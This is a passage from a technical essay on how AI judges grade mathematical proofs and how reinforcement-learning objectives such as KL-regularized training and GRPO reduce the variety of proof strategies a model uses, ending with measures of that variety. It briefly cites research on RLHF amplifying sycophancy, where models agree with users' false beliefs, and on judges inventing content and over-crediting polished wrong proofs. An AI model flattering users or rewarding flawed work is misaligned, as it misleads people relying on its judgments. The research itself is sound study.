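Human graders may also disagree more about unusual work, and some evidence suggests that AI judges do worse when humans disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human annotations for each example in a study of open-ended requests. Scores from AI judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the raters, even when the overall quality was comparable. This result applies only loosely to proofs, because the requests had no single right answer, while a proof is either valid or not.

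The clearest case of judges undervaluing correct work comes from research-level mathematics. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 70 problems written by university faculty. Each problem came with one correct expert solution and nine model solutions, four correct and five wrong. Reviewers had checked the models' reasoning as well as their final answers. Four open-weight models then scored every solution from 1 to 10 without seeing a reference, and the researchers averaged 64 readings.

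| Judge | Problems where the expert's solution beat the average wrong one | Problems where the average correct solution beat the average wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% | 76% |

A perfect judge would reach 100% in both columns. Two of these judges scored the expert's correct solution above the average wrong one on fewer than half the problems. Son and colleagues also counted how often a solution scored above the average for all solutions to the same problem. With Qwen3-30B as judge, the experts' solutions beat that average 46% of the time and the wrong ones 53%. With Qwen3-235B, the correct solutions written by models beat it 90% of the time.

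So these judges did under-score valid solutions by a lot, but probably not because of the choice of strategy. Son and colleagues attribute the gap to the experts' style, which is often terse and relies on intuition. In one example, the problem comes down to counting certain subsets of a symmetry group. The expert's solution and a model's correct solution use the same argument and reach the same answer, 11,504. The expert's solution is three short statements, while the model's also includes an explanation of why the sum reduces to a count.

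Other expert solutions leave out much more. One reduces its problem to a long calculation and then stops, on the grounds that the rest is standard algebra. The judges were told that "partial or high level arguments are insufficient unless explicitly justified", so a low mark for this solution followed the rules, and some of the gap is fair.

Son and colleagues also propose grading a solution by giving it to a model as a worked example and measuring how often the model then solves closely related problems. With the same four models, this method scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on 74% to 86% of the problems. This suggests that the experts' terse solutions contained useful mathematics that the judges had undervalued. A sketch can be a useful example without being a complete proof, though, so the result doesn't show that the experts' solutions deserved full marks.

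Reward models did worse than any of the judges. AceMath-72B-RM, which gives a score without writing an assessment, never rated the expert's solution above the average wrong one. But it was bad at telling correct solutions from wrong ones in general, preferring the average correct solution on only 13% of the problems. Son and colleagues did not use step-scoring reward models, because earlier work had found them less stable.

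### The effect of a reference solution

Ma and colleagues found that, among proofs experts had marked from 5 to 7, o3 gave 0.8 points more on average when it had the reference solution and marking scheme than when it had neither. Anchoring in its simplest form, where a judge takes marks off any proof that departs from the reference, would have lowered the average mark for these proofs. For weak proofs, marked from 0 to 2, o3 was too generous by an average of 1.7 points without this material.

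Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme raised the average mark given by each of the six judges in the main comparison by between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Adding the marking scheme to the reference solution lowered the average mark for all six. With the marking scheme alone, o3 was 0.38 points stricter than the experts, and adding the reference solution removed almost all of that difference. If the grading material does make judges too strict with unusual proofs, the marking scheme is a more likely cause than the reference solution.

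Although good proofs gain 0.8 points on average, a minority of them could still lose points. Suppose 80% of the good proofs follow the reference and gain 1.2 points each, while the other 20% take a different route and lose 0.8 points each. The average change is 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. Testing this would require labelling each good proof by strategy and comparing the score changes of the two groups.

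The evidence of bias is better for partial credit. Experts who reviewed the AI-written marking schemes for Ma and colleagues complained that partial credit usually followed the steps of the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the official scheme awarded points for how strong a bound a solver proved, by any method, while the AI-written scheme awarded them for the steps of one particular proof. A solver who proved a respectable bound another way could therefore earn less than one who completed the opening steps of the official proof but proved no bound.

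This asymmetry concerns incomplete work, so it falls outside the first premise, which compares two complete solutions. It could still affect training, because most rollouts on hard problems are incomplete. If a policy gets partial credit only on the official route, training will reinforce that route more than others.

Marks also depend on which marking scheme the judge receives. When Ma and colleagues generated a second set of schemes with the same model and prompt, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. With schemes written by o3, the error was 1.20. The reference solutions were the same in all three cases. The choice of scheme may matter even more for a proof that uses a different method from the reference solution, because it takes more interpretation to fit such a proof to any of these schemes, but the experiment did not separate these proofs from the rest.

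*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* shows that AI judges can grade badly even when a proof follows the same approach as the reference solution. For the main test set, the researchers created 48 flawed proofs by inserting errors into the reference solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

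The judges also differed greatly in how leniently they marked. With the standard prompt and a single reading, Kimi K2.5 marked the proofs 2.24 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked them 0.69 points too low. Someone who saw DeepSeek give an unusual proof a low mark could easily attribute the mark to the proof's method, but DeepSeek marks conventional proofs strictly too.

Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed better with the experts when the models had no reference material. The researchers found that these models often could not follow the reference solution and made things up instead. This is a concern because small judges are preferred for training, and a judge that can't follow the reference is unlikely to be able to tell whether a different proof also works.

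The study also trained judges on flawed proofs, which made them much more accurate. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B marked proofs 3.23 points too high on average, compared with 0.27 afterwards. However, a language model produced the training data by paraphrasing reference solutions and inserting errors, so nearly every substantial departure from the reference is a mistake. A judge trained on this data could learn to treat any departure as a mistake, and would then mark down a telescoping proof just because it differs from the reference. Adding correct proofs by other methods to the training data would be an obvious precaution.

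### Instructions to credit other methods

If judges do undervalue other methods, the easiest remedy is to tell them not to. The strict prompt that Qu and colleagues chose for training and the *RefGrader* prompts both allow for other methods, in the different ways described earlier.

The two approaches could treat the telescoping proof differently. The proof has no separate base case, so the strict prompt gives the judge two conflicting instructions. The judge can accept starting the sum from 0² as a substitute for the base case, or deduct a point for the missing step. The *RefGrader* test avoids the conflict because the judge checks only whether the cancellation is valid and whether n² follows from it. The test is also more demanding of a bad proof. For the student's fragment about the geometric sequence, it would have directed the judge to the verification that the student never did.

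No one has shown which rule treats valid unusual proofs more fairly. Qu and colleagues chose the prompt that agreed best with human marks over a whole set of proofs, but a prompt can do well on that measure and still under-score the unusual ones. Suppose one proof in 20 is correct but unusual, and a strict prompt wrongly takes 2 points off each of these. That adds only 0.1 to the average error. In tests by Ma and colleagues, switching from the flexible to the strict instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 0.11, to 1.23. An improvement of that size on ordinary proofs would hide the harm to the unusual ones.

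In the same tests, the strict instruction lowered the marks given by all three judges by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. It made two of the judges more accurate, but all three became worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. This is a concern for training with GRPO, which compares each solution with others in its group, so the ranking may matter more than the average error. The measure is coarse, with only three proofs per problem, and unusual proofs may not be the reason the rankings got worse. Still, the result is consistent with strict grading moving some good proofs below worse ones.

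Other attempts to improve judges by rewording the prompt have had little success. Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify each student answer, including the validity of any alternative method, before scoring it. The share of answers misgraded by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Telling it to continue unclear reasoning in the student's own direction and choose the most charitable reading also raised the share, to 33.9%. Gemini's large errors seem to have been mostly overly generous scores, so extra charity was unlikely to help.

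Son and colleagues compared their judging prompt with two others, one of them based on ProofGrader's, using both GPT-OSS models. The rankings of solutions were almost the same, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. This suggests that a judge's ranking depends much more on how it interprets the mathematics than on the details of its instructions. But none of the three prompts was designed to make the judge more open to rare methods, so an instruction written for that purpose might still help.

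### Letting a proof checker decide

A more radical remedy is to have a program, not the judge, check whether a proof is valid. In a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks every step. A proof that passes is valid whatever method it uses, so correct proofs by induction and by telescoping would both get full marks.

Models usually write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which must be translated into formal language before it can be formally checked. Ma and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that formal checking offers certainty, but chose to work on judges because automatic translation was brittle. AI systems have since become much better at formal proof, which weakens this objection.

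Translation can still go wrong in ways that particularly affect unusual proofs. Suppose a translation program fails to formalise the telescoping proof and produces an induction proof of the same claim instead. The checker will accept the induction proof, which shows that the claim is true but not that the submitted argument works. A developer who wants to grade the argument therefore has to make sure the formal version follows it.

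The opposite failure is more worrying for variety. A valid proof may fail to translate because it relies on an area of mathematics that the formal library covers poorly. If failed translations earn low rewards, formal checking would replace the judge's preference with a bias towards methods that have good library support, many of which will be the standard ones.

Developers could avoid this by using the checker only to raise marks. A proof that translates faithfully and passes would get full marks for validity, even if the judge had marked it down, and one that fails to translate would keep the judge's mark. This would correct the marks of some valid unusual proofs and would never penalise one for gaps in the library. It would not address partial credit, where the best evidence of unfair treatment lies, or wrong proofs that the judge had marked too high.

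### The better-documented error

Judges that give too much credit to wrong work are much easier to find. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, three of the four judges in the main comparison of grading methods over-marked flawed proofs by 1.3 to 2.3 points under the standard prompt. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that had been of little use as worked examples but that GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a judge, had scored above average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to verify the argument, and 31% relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions.

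The judges in that study therefore rewarded some wrong solutions that skipped steps, while often giving low marks to experts' correct solutions that also skipped steps. Polished presentation is a plausible reason for the difference. It would also explain why a model's standard-looking proof might score higher than a person's unusual one, even if the choice of strategy did not affect the score.

Direct evidence for the first premise is weak. It consists of a few cases in which a correct solution lost marks for untidiness or brevity, complaints about partial credit, and a gap between expert-written and model-written solutions that has a better explanation than strategy. None of it shows how many points a solution loses for using a rare strategy, all else being equal. The evidence against the premise is not much stronger, since the empty category in *RealMath-Eval* and the 0.8-point gain in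 ProofBench could both occur even if judges applied a modest penalty.

The size of any penalty probably also depends on how strict the judge is. Qwen3-235B scored most of the solutions in the study by Son and colleagues close to 10, which leaves little room to mark a correct proof down for being unusual. Lenient judges also reward wrong proofs, so developers have good reason to replace them with stricter ones. If developers check a stricter judge mainly on flawed proofs and conventional correct ones, they could introduce a penalty for unusual methods without noticing.

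## How a small score gap makes one strategy dominant

The grading studies do not rule out a modest penalty on unusual methods. Suppose a judge scores proofs from 0 to 1 and gives correct induction proofs 0.9 and correct telescoping proofs 0.8. A student would hardly notice the difference, but a policy trained on these scores can start by using both methods and end up using induction almost every time.

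### The best policy under a drift penalty

Many training algorithms try to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref. Averaging log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over solutions sampled from the policy gives an estimate of it. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on solutions that the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

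GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build on a known formula for the policy that maximises this quantity:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds because writing r as β log exp(r/β) turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is largest at π = π*.

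Z(x) cancels when we compare two solutions to the same problem. If every write-up of a strategy gets the same score, the comparison also holds for whole strategies:

final ratio = reference ratio × exp(score gap / β)

Suppose the reference model uses induction 70% of the time and telescoping 30%. With equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the split stays at 70:30. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponential is e², or about 7.4. The ratio rises from 2.33 to 17.2, and induction's share rises to about 94.5%. A smaller β makes the effect far stronger:

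| β | The gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by | Induction's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 74.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 86.4% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 94.5% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.998% |

At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the multiplier has 44 digits. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every solution the reference model can write keeps a nonzero probability. A probability of 10⁻⁴³ is nonzero, but a solution that unlikely will never be sampled in practice.

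Real judges give different scores to different write-ups of the same strategy, and the spread of those scores can matter as much as their average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but their main theorem covers any trait. A trait becomes more common under the optimal policy exactly when it correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the reference model's outputs. If β is large, this depends on whether outputs with the trait score higher on average than those without it, while if β is small, the highest scores matter most.

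Suppose every induction proof gets 0.85, while half the telescoping write-ups get 1.0 and the other half 0.5. Telescoping has the lower average, 0.75. With β = 1, its share falls from 30% to 28.6%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 81%, because the policy learns to write telescoping proofs that get full marks. This requires lasting score differences between write-ups, since training averages out a judge's random variation from one reading to the next. Someone who knew only the average gap between strategies could therefore wrongly predict which one would dominate.

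### When familiarity earns points

The fixed gap of 0.1 is the simplest case. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the score includes α log π_ref(y | x), so the gap depends on how much more typical one solution is than the other. Putting that term into the optimum gives exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Together with the π_ref already there, this makes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

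Among equally good solutions, the policy therefore samples in proportion to π_ref^γ. If α equals β, γ is 2, and a 70:30 split becomes 0.49:0.09, or about 84:16. With γ = 3, it becomes 93:7. An even split would stay even, but a strategy that starts at 1% would fall to about 0.01% with γ = 2, because typicality bias causes the largest proportional drop in strategies that were already rare.

Putting the published α of 0.57 directly into this formula would give a meaningless result, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to average log-likelihoods per token and the formula needs the log-probability of the whole solution. If we did so with β = 0.05, γ would be 12.4 and induction's share would be more than 99.99%. For proofs of 200 tokens, dividing α by 200 gives γ = 1.06, and induction's share is 71%. The 71% isn't a forecast either, because the fitted α describes the odds that human raters prefer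 one chat response to another, and β has to be in the units of a particular judge's score.

A judge that scores only wording can still change the mix of strategies. Suppose the policy writes induction proofs in two equally likely phrasings and telescoping proofs in eight. A typicality bonus strong enough to square the probability of each phrasing multiplies induction's weight by 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 and telescoping's by 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8. The 70:30 split becomes 90:10, although the judge does not score the method. Textbook strategies plausibly vary less in phrasing than rare ones, so this side effect would usually favour them.

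### What GRPO does with a tenth of a point

The optimum is where training would end up if it ran perfectly. Standard GRPO also amplifies small score gaps at every step.

In the earlier group of eight correct proofs, six use induction and two use telescoping. If the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 7 and 5, the advantages are still +0.58 for induction and −1.73 for telescoping. An answer check would give all eight proofs an advantage of zero.

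Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap, so a gap of 0.001 would have given the same result. If a fraction p of the group gets the higher of two scores, the two advantages always differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is at least 2. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, only the sign of the score difference affects the advantages.

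The judge's preference matters much less when some of the solutions are wrong. Suppose the group has three induction proofs at 0.9, one telescoping proof at 0.8 and four faulty proofs at 0.1. The advantages are then +1.06, +0.80 and −1.00, so the update reinforces telescoping only a little less than induction. A small preference determines the whole update only on problems that the policy solves every time, and these become more common as training succeeds.

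Normalization also magnifies random differences between scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's update that grows as the spread of rewards within the group shrinks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested training without dividing by this spread. With a learned reward model on open-ended requests, removing this step raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, rose from 2.08 to 2.28. The model produced 5.28 before this training, so normalization explains only a small part of the loss. On mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1, removing normalization made little difference.

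Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison because the right behaviour is to report an honest probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) compared training runs that were identical except for the division. Accuracy was similar with and without it, but the runs with it produced probabilities that were too extreme.

Some developers already leave the division out. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this is the main difference between GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO. Without the division, the advantages in the all-correct group would be +0.025 and −0.075, which are small compared with those from problems where some solutions fail. But *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, dividing by each problem's own standard deviation speeds up learning, and predicts that the benefit is largest when the problems that still provide a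 training signal differ a lot. It also tests dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With a judge, that would keep a score gap of 0.1 small relative to the gap between right and wrong proofs.

### Narrowing without a biased judge

Policies can also lose variety when the reward is the same for all correct solutions. Theorists disagree about why this happens and, to some extent, about whether it must.

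*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of the argument about human preferences, using the example of two responses, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. Without a drift penalty, the policy that maximises reward always gives the first response. With the penalty, the final split combines the reward's preference with the reference model's own, so the policy inherits the reference model's imbalance even if the reward model represents people perfectly. Xiao and colleagues called the extreme case, where the minority view vanishes, preference collapse. To prevent it, they replaced the drift penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely. For one small model this produced gibberish, and they had to limit the bonus to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference model.

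GX-Chen and colleagues applied the same formula to answer-checked rewards. All correct solutions score 1, so the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions whatever the value of β. If telescoping makes up 1% of the reference model's correct solutions, it also makes up 1% of the optimal policy's. The researchers count this as a failure of the objective because training never increases a rare solution's share of the correct ones. The effect is much milder than that of a biased judge, which makes telescoping rarer relative to induction.

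Their experiment narrowed the model's answers more than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 and gave both answers a reward of 1. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model already favoured. The optimal policy would have kept giving both in the original proportions, so something about how training proceeded must have removed the second answer.

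Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the extra reinforcement that common solutions receive. In their simplified model, each possible outcome i has a probability pᵢ and an advantage aᵢ, and the log-ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

If two strategies are equally correct, they have the same advantage a, and the rate is a(pᵢ − pⱼ). The more common strategy extends its lead, and does so faster as the lead grows.

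The effect can be large. Suppose a policy solves a problem in half of its attempts, 35% of attempts by induction and 15% by telescoping, and all its wrong answers are treated as one outcome. By these equations, induction's share of the correct solutions rises from 70% to about 82% by the time accuracy reaches 90%, and to about 93% when accuracy reaches 99%. This happens without a judge, but it depends on failures and stops once every solution in a group is correct.

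In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derive the same feedback loop and check it in a toy problem with three correct outputs. An output that started ahead took over, and when all three started equal, chance differences in the first samples decided which one did. They add that a strategy is very hard to recover once it becomes rare. With 16 rollouts per problem, a strategy used 1% of the time appears in about 15% of groups, and one used 0.1% of the time in fewer than 2%.

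*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about GRPO. Its Diversity Decay Theorem makes separate predictions for three training methods that reward correctness. The last column of this table extends those predictions to a judge that slightly prefers induction.

| Method | Two correct solutions under a correctness reward | With a judge that prefers induction |
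|---|---|---|
| STaR, which trains a model on its own successful solutions | The more common one takes over | A pass mark of 0.85 would exclude telescoping altogether |
| GRPO | Their ratio has no systematic trend, but random sampling makes it wander until one disappears | The ratio moves steadily towards induction |
| DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions | Their probabilities become more equal | The judge can rank induction above telescoping, which correctness labels never do |

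Sinha and colleagues expect GRPO to favour the common strategy systematically, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar expect random drift. They disagree because they model updates differently. Sinha and colleagues give every outcome its own adjustable number and take plain gradient steps, so an outcome that the policy samples twice as often moves twice as fast. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a geometry in which equal advantages change log-probabilities by equal amounts. Neither approach quite fits a language model, because its strategies all depend on the same weights. Reinforcing induction on one problem may make it more likely on many others.

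Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable also needs qualifying. They prove it for a policy that maximises expected reward alone. With a strong enough drift penalty, the optimal policy keeps both strategies, though training may not reach it.

Researchers also disagree about how much the direction of the KL penalty matters. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) both attribute the narrowing to the usual direction, which averages over the policy's own solutions and is known to make the policy settle on a few of them. The opposite direction, forward KL, averages over the reference model's solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than β and the size of the rewards, because a flexible enough model can represent several strategies under either penalty.

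They are right that neither direction of the penalty helps the rarer strategy when scores are equal. With a biased judge, however, their formulas give quite different results for the two directions. For a score gap of 0.1 and β = 0.05, a forward penalty leaves telescoping with 11%, compared with 5.5% under the usual penalty. With β = 0.001, the forward penalty leaves it with 0.3% and the usual penalty with practically nothing. A strategy at 0.3% is rare but can still turn up in sampling.

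### Two changed objectives

GX-Chen and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues both propose changing the reward so that the best policy keeps several good solutions.

The first proposal is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good solution. Among the sampled solutions that reach it, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, the anchor z. Every good solution y then gets a new reward:

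r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The second term gives rarer solutions exactly the bonus they need to offset their lower starting probability. With a 70:30 split and β = 0.05, the bonus for telescoping is 0.05 × log(7/3), or about 0.042, and the optimum becomes 50:50. In the task with two correct answers, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on open-ended chat requests with a learned reward model. Two versions of MARA averaged 4.14 and 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, but a measure based on similarity of meaning did not improve.

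MARA can remove a judge's bias entirely, because the new reward for a solution that scores at least τ doesn't depend on its original score. If τ is 0.8, the telescoping proof qualifies and its reward becomes 0.942. If τ is 0.85, the proof keeps its score of 0.8 and the score gap is amplified as usual. Where no natural threshold exists, GX-Chen and colleagues set τ at a high percentile of the scores in the batch, which could easily exclude solutions that a biased judge has marked down.

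MARA also uses the probability of an entire text. Wording that lowers a proof's log-probability by 10 would add a bonus of 0.5, about twelve times the bonus for choosing telescoping. To preserve a range of strategies, a developer would have to use the probability of the strategy instead, which is harder to compute.

The second proposal, inverse probability scaling, targets the feedback loop. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. In the example with eight correct solutions, induction has a frequency of 0.75, so its reward becomes 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. Telescoping has a frequency of 0.25, so its reward becomes 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. After normalization, the advantages are −0.58 for induction and +1.73 for telescoping, the same sizes as under the judge's raw scores but with opposite signs. Training now settles at about 53% induction and 47% telescoping, in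 proportion to their original rewards, so the judge's preference remains but is no longer amplified.

HypoSpace is a benchmark whose problems each have a known set of valid answers. On three kinds of HypoSpace task, models trained with ordinary GRPO recovered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers, and models trained with the scaled rewards recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. The frequencies used to scale the rewards come from small groups, so they are noisy. On one of the tasks, models trained with groups of four recovered only 18%.

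Inverse scaling would be harder to apply to proofs. A program can tell when two HypoSpace answers are the same, but someone has to decide when two proofs share a strategy. Partial credit would also be a problem. If the judge gives a flawed approach 0.3, the policy would use it 15% of the time under proportional sampling (0.3 out of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3). Under an ordinary objective, the steep exponential eliminates bad proofs as well as telescoping, and inverse scaling weakens both effects. Inverse scaling therefore suits an answer check, which gives wrong solutions zero, better than a judge that gives nearly everything some credit.

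### What a biased judge adds

One effect of a biased judge is to change which strategy wins, even if the policy would narrow anyway. Under an answer check, the strategy the policy already used most usually wins, or chance decides if the strategies started level, so the winner can differ between problems and runs. A judge that scores textbook methods higher shifts the policy toward them every time, and can make a strategy dominant even if the policy initially used it less. If the reference model used telescoping 70% of the time and induction 30%, a score gap of 0.1 in induction's favour, with β = 0.05, would raise induction's share to 76%.

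The judge's scores also continue to change the policy after an answer check would stop doing so. Once the policy solves a problem every time, an answer check gives every solution the same score, and the remaining mix of strategies is fairly stable. A judge's scores still vary. If the judge favours induction, each further step moves the policy towards it. Even an unbiased judge adds random noise, which normalization amplifies, and this can speed up the drift towards a single strategy.

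A drift penalty would eventually stop the movement, but some developers, including Qu and colleagues, train without one. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, a constant gap with no penalty multiplies the ratio by exp(gap × training time). This is the formula for the optimum with training time in place of 1/β. Stopping early therefore protects variety as a penalty would, and training longer makes a given bias worse.

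Researchers could use these differences to separate a judge's influence from ordinary narrowing. They could choose problems that a policy always solves, using each of two methods about half the time, then train several copies with different random seeds. With an answer check, the copies should hardly change their mix of methods on those problems. Training on other problems might shift some copies, but those should not all shift towards the textbook method. With a fair but noisy judge, the copies should drift in different directions. With a biased judge, most should move towards the same method, and faster with normalization than without it.

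## Counting the strategies a model uses

To find out whether training has made telescoping rarer, researchers have to count how often a model uses it before and after. Pass@k doesn't measure this, because a model that solves every problem by induction can score as well as one that uses several methods. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) trained models to write database queries. Two of the models solved similar shares of the questions within 128 attempts (73.7% and 74.8%), but one found an average of 6.2 distinct correct strategies per question and the other found 9.1.

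Most measures of variety are cheaper than counting strategies, and less direct. They compare the words, meanings, equations or steps of different solutions.

### Words and meanings

The simplest measures compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. If G(A) and G(B) are the n-grams in two solutions, the n-gram distance is

d(A, B) = 1 − |G(A) ∩ G(B)| / |G(A) ∪ G(B)|

The distance between two solutions is the fraction of their different n-grams that appear in only one of them. Two solutions with no n-gram in common have a distance of 1. Distinct-n is a similar measure for a whole set of texts: the number of different n-grams divided by the total number.

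Self-BLEU also works on a set. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much of a text's wording also appears in some reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each of the N solutions in a set S against all the others and takes the average:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(sᵢ, the rest of S)

A high value means that the solutions are alike, so researchers usually report 1 − Self-BLEU.

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model E, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two solutions is

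d(A, B) = 1 − E(A)·E(B) / (‖E(A)‖ ‖E(B)‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way.

One can average this distance over all pairs in a set, but the average is hard to interpret. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that works more like a count. It starts from a table K of the similarities between every two of n solutions, where a solution has a similarity of 1 with itself. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

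Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score equals n, the number of solutions, if they have nothing in common, and 1 if they are all the same. Suppose six of eight proofs use induction and two use telescoping, and the similarity is 1 within a strategy and 0 between strategies. The nonzero eigenvalues are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75. It is less than 2 because the model uses one strategy more than the other.

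Real embeddings do not give such clean similarities. If all eight proofs use induction, but differences in wording lower every pairwise similarity to 0.9, the score is 1.6, almost as high as the score for two strategies. Friedman and Dieng leave the choice of similarity function to the user, and for proofs this choice largely determines what the score measures.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that differ in how sensitive they are to rare items. Suppose a model uses one strategy 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. If answers count as identical within a strategy and completely different across strategies, the standard score is 1.06 and the score of order 0.1 is 1.72. The low-order score therefore seems better for checking whether a rare strategy survives. But it also magnifies small differences in wording, and would give the eight induction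 proofs a score of 6.7.

### Equations and steps

Other measures are meant to isolate the mathematics. The distinct-equations measure is the number of different equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations. It can still be raised by differences in notation alone. For example, one induction proof might contain n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², and another might write the same fact as (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1. These count as two different equations, although both proofs use the same strategy.

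*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 solutions to each of a set of grade-school word problems and measured the fraction of distinct final answers, the fraction of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and the average similarity of embeddings. Operation sequences suit these problems because each step is a simple calculation such as 5 + 3 = 8. But two solutions that do the same independent calculations in a different order would have different sequences, and a proof of a general claim may contain no arithmetic to extract.

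Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, compare solutions step by step. A language model condenses each solution into a short list of steps. For each of the m steps in the shorter list, they find the closest step in the longer list, and they average the distances:

RPD(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here d is the cosine distance between the embeddings of two steps. The matching runs from the shorter list to the longer one, so the score stays low when the longer solution is only a more detailed version of the shorter one.

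Ju and colleagues used 100 problems to test measures of how different two solutions are. For each problem, they took the two solutions that a measure placed furthest apart and asked a separate judge whether the strategies differed. The judge found different strategies for 53% of problems with Reasoning Path Divergence, which compares the solutions' steps, 40% with embeddings of the full text, and 27% with random pairs. Comparing steps helped, but the pairs it selected still often shared a strategy.

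### Sorting solutions by strategy

The most direct method is to have a judge sort the correct solutions into groups. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, gave their judge an explicit definition. Two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three ways:

- the mathematical tools they use, such as algebra or geometry
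- the way they set up the problem, for instance with an auxiliary function or by direct substitution
- the viewpoint from which they represent it, such as coordinates or classical geometry

The judge, GPT-5.2, groups solutions by strategy, in batches of up to eight, then compares one representative of each group to merge groups across batches. Early prompts produced too many groups, so the final prompt includes instructions to merge solutions when in doubt and to ignore differences in notation, order of steps and level of detail.

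Once the solutions are in groups, strategy coverage, or cov@N, is the expected number of groups in a random selection of N correct solutions. If there are M correct solutions and nᵢ of them are in group i, then

cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the chance that the selection contains nothing from group i. With six induction proofs and two telescoping proofs, a selection of four always includes an induction proof. It has no telescoping proof in 15 of the 70 possible selections, so cov@4 is 1 + 55/70, or 1.79. Cov@4 would be 1.5 if there were seven induction proofs and one telescoping proof.

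Moussa and colleagues use a similar measure, U@k, which is the expected number of distinct correct strategies in k attempts. The attempts can include failures. If c_s of n attempts are correct and use strategy s, then

U@k = Σ_s [1 − C(n − c_s, k) / C(n, k)]

They also measure retention, the share of the base model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces. For a question on which the base model found the set of strategies S₀ and the trained model found S₁, it is

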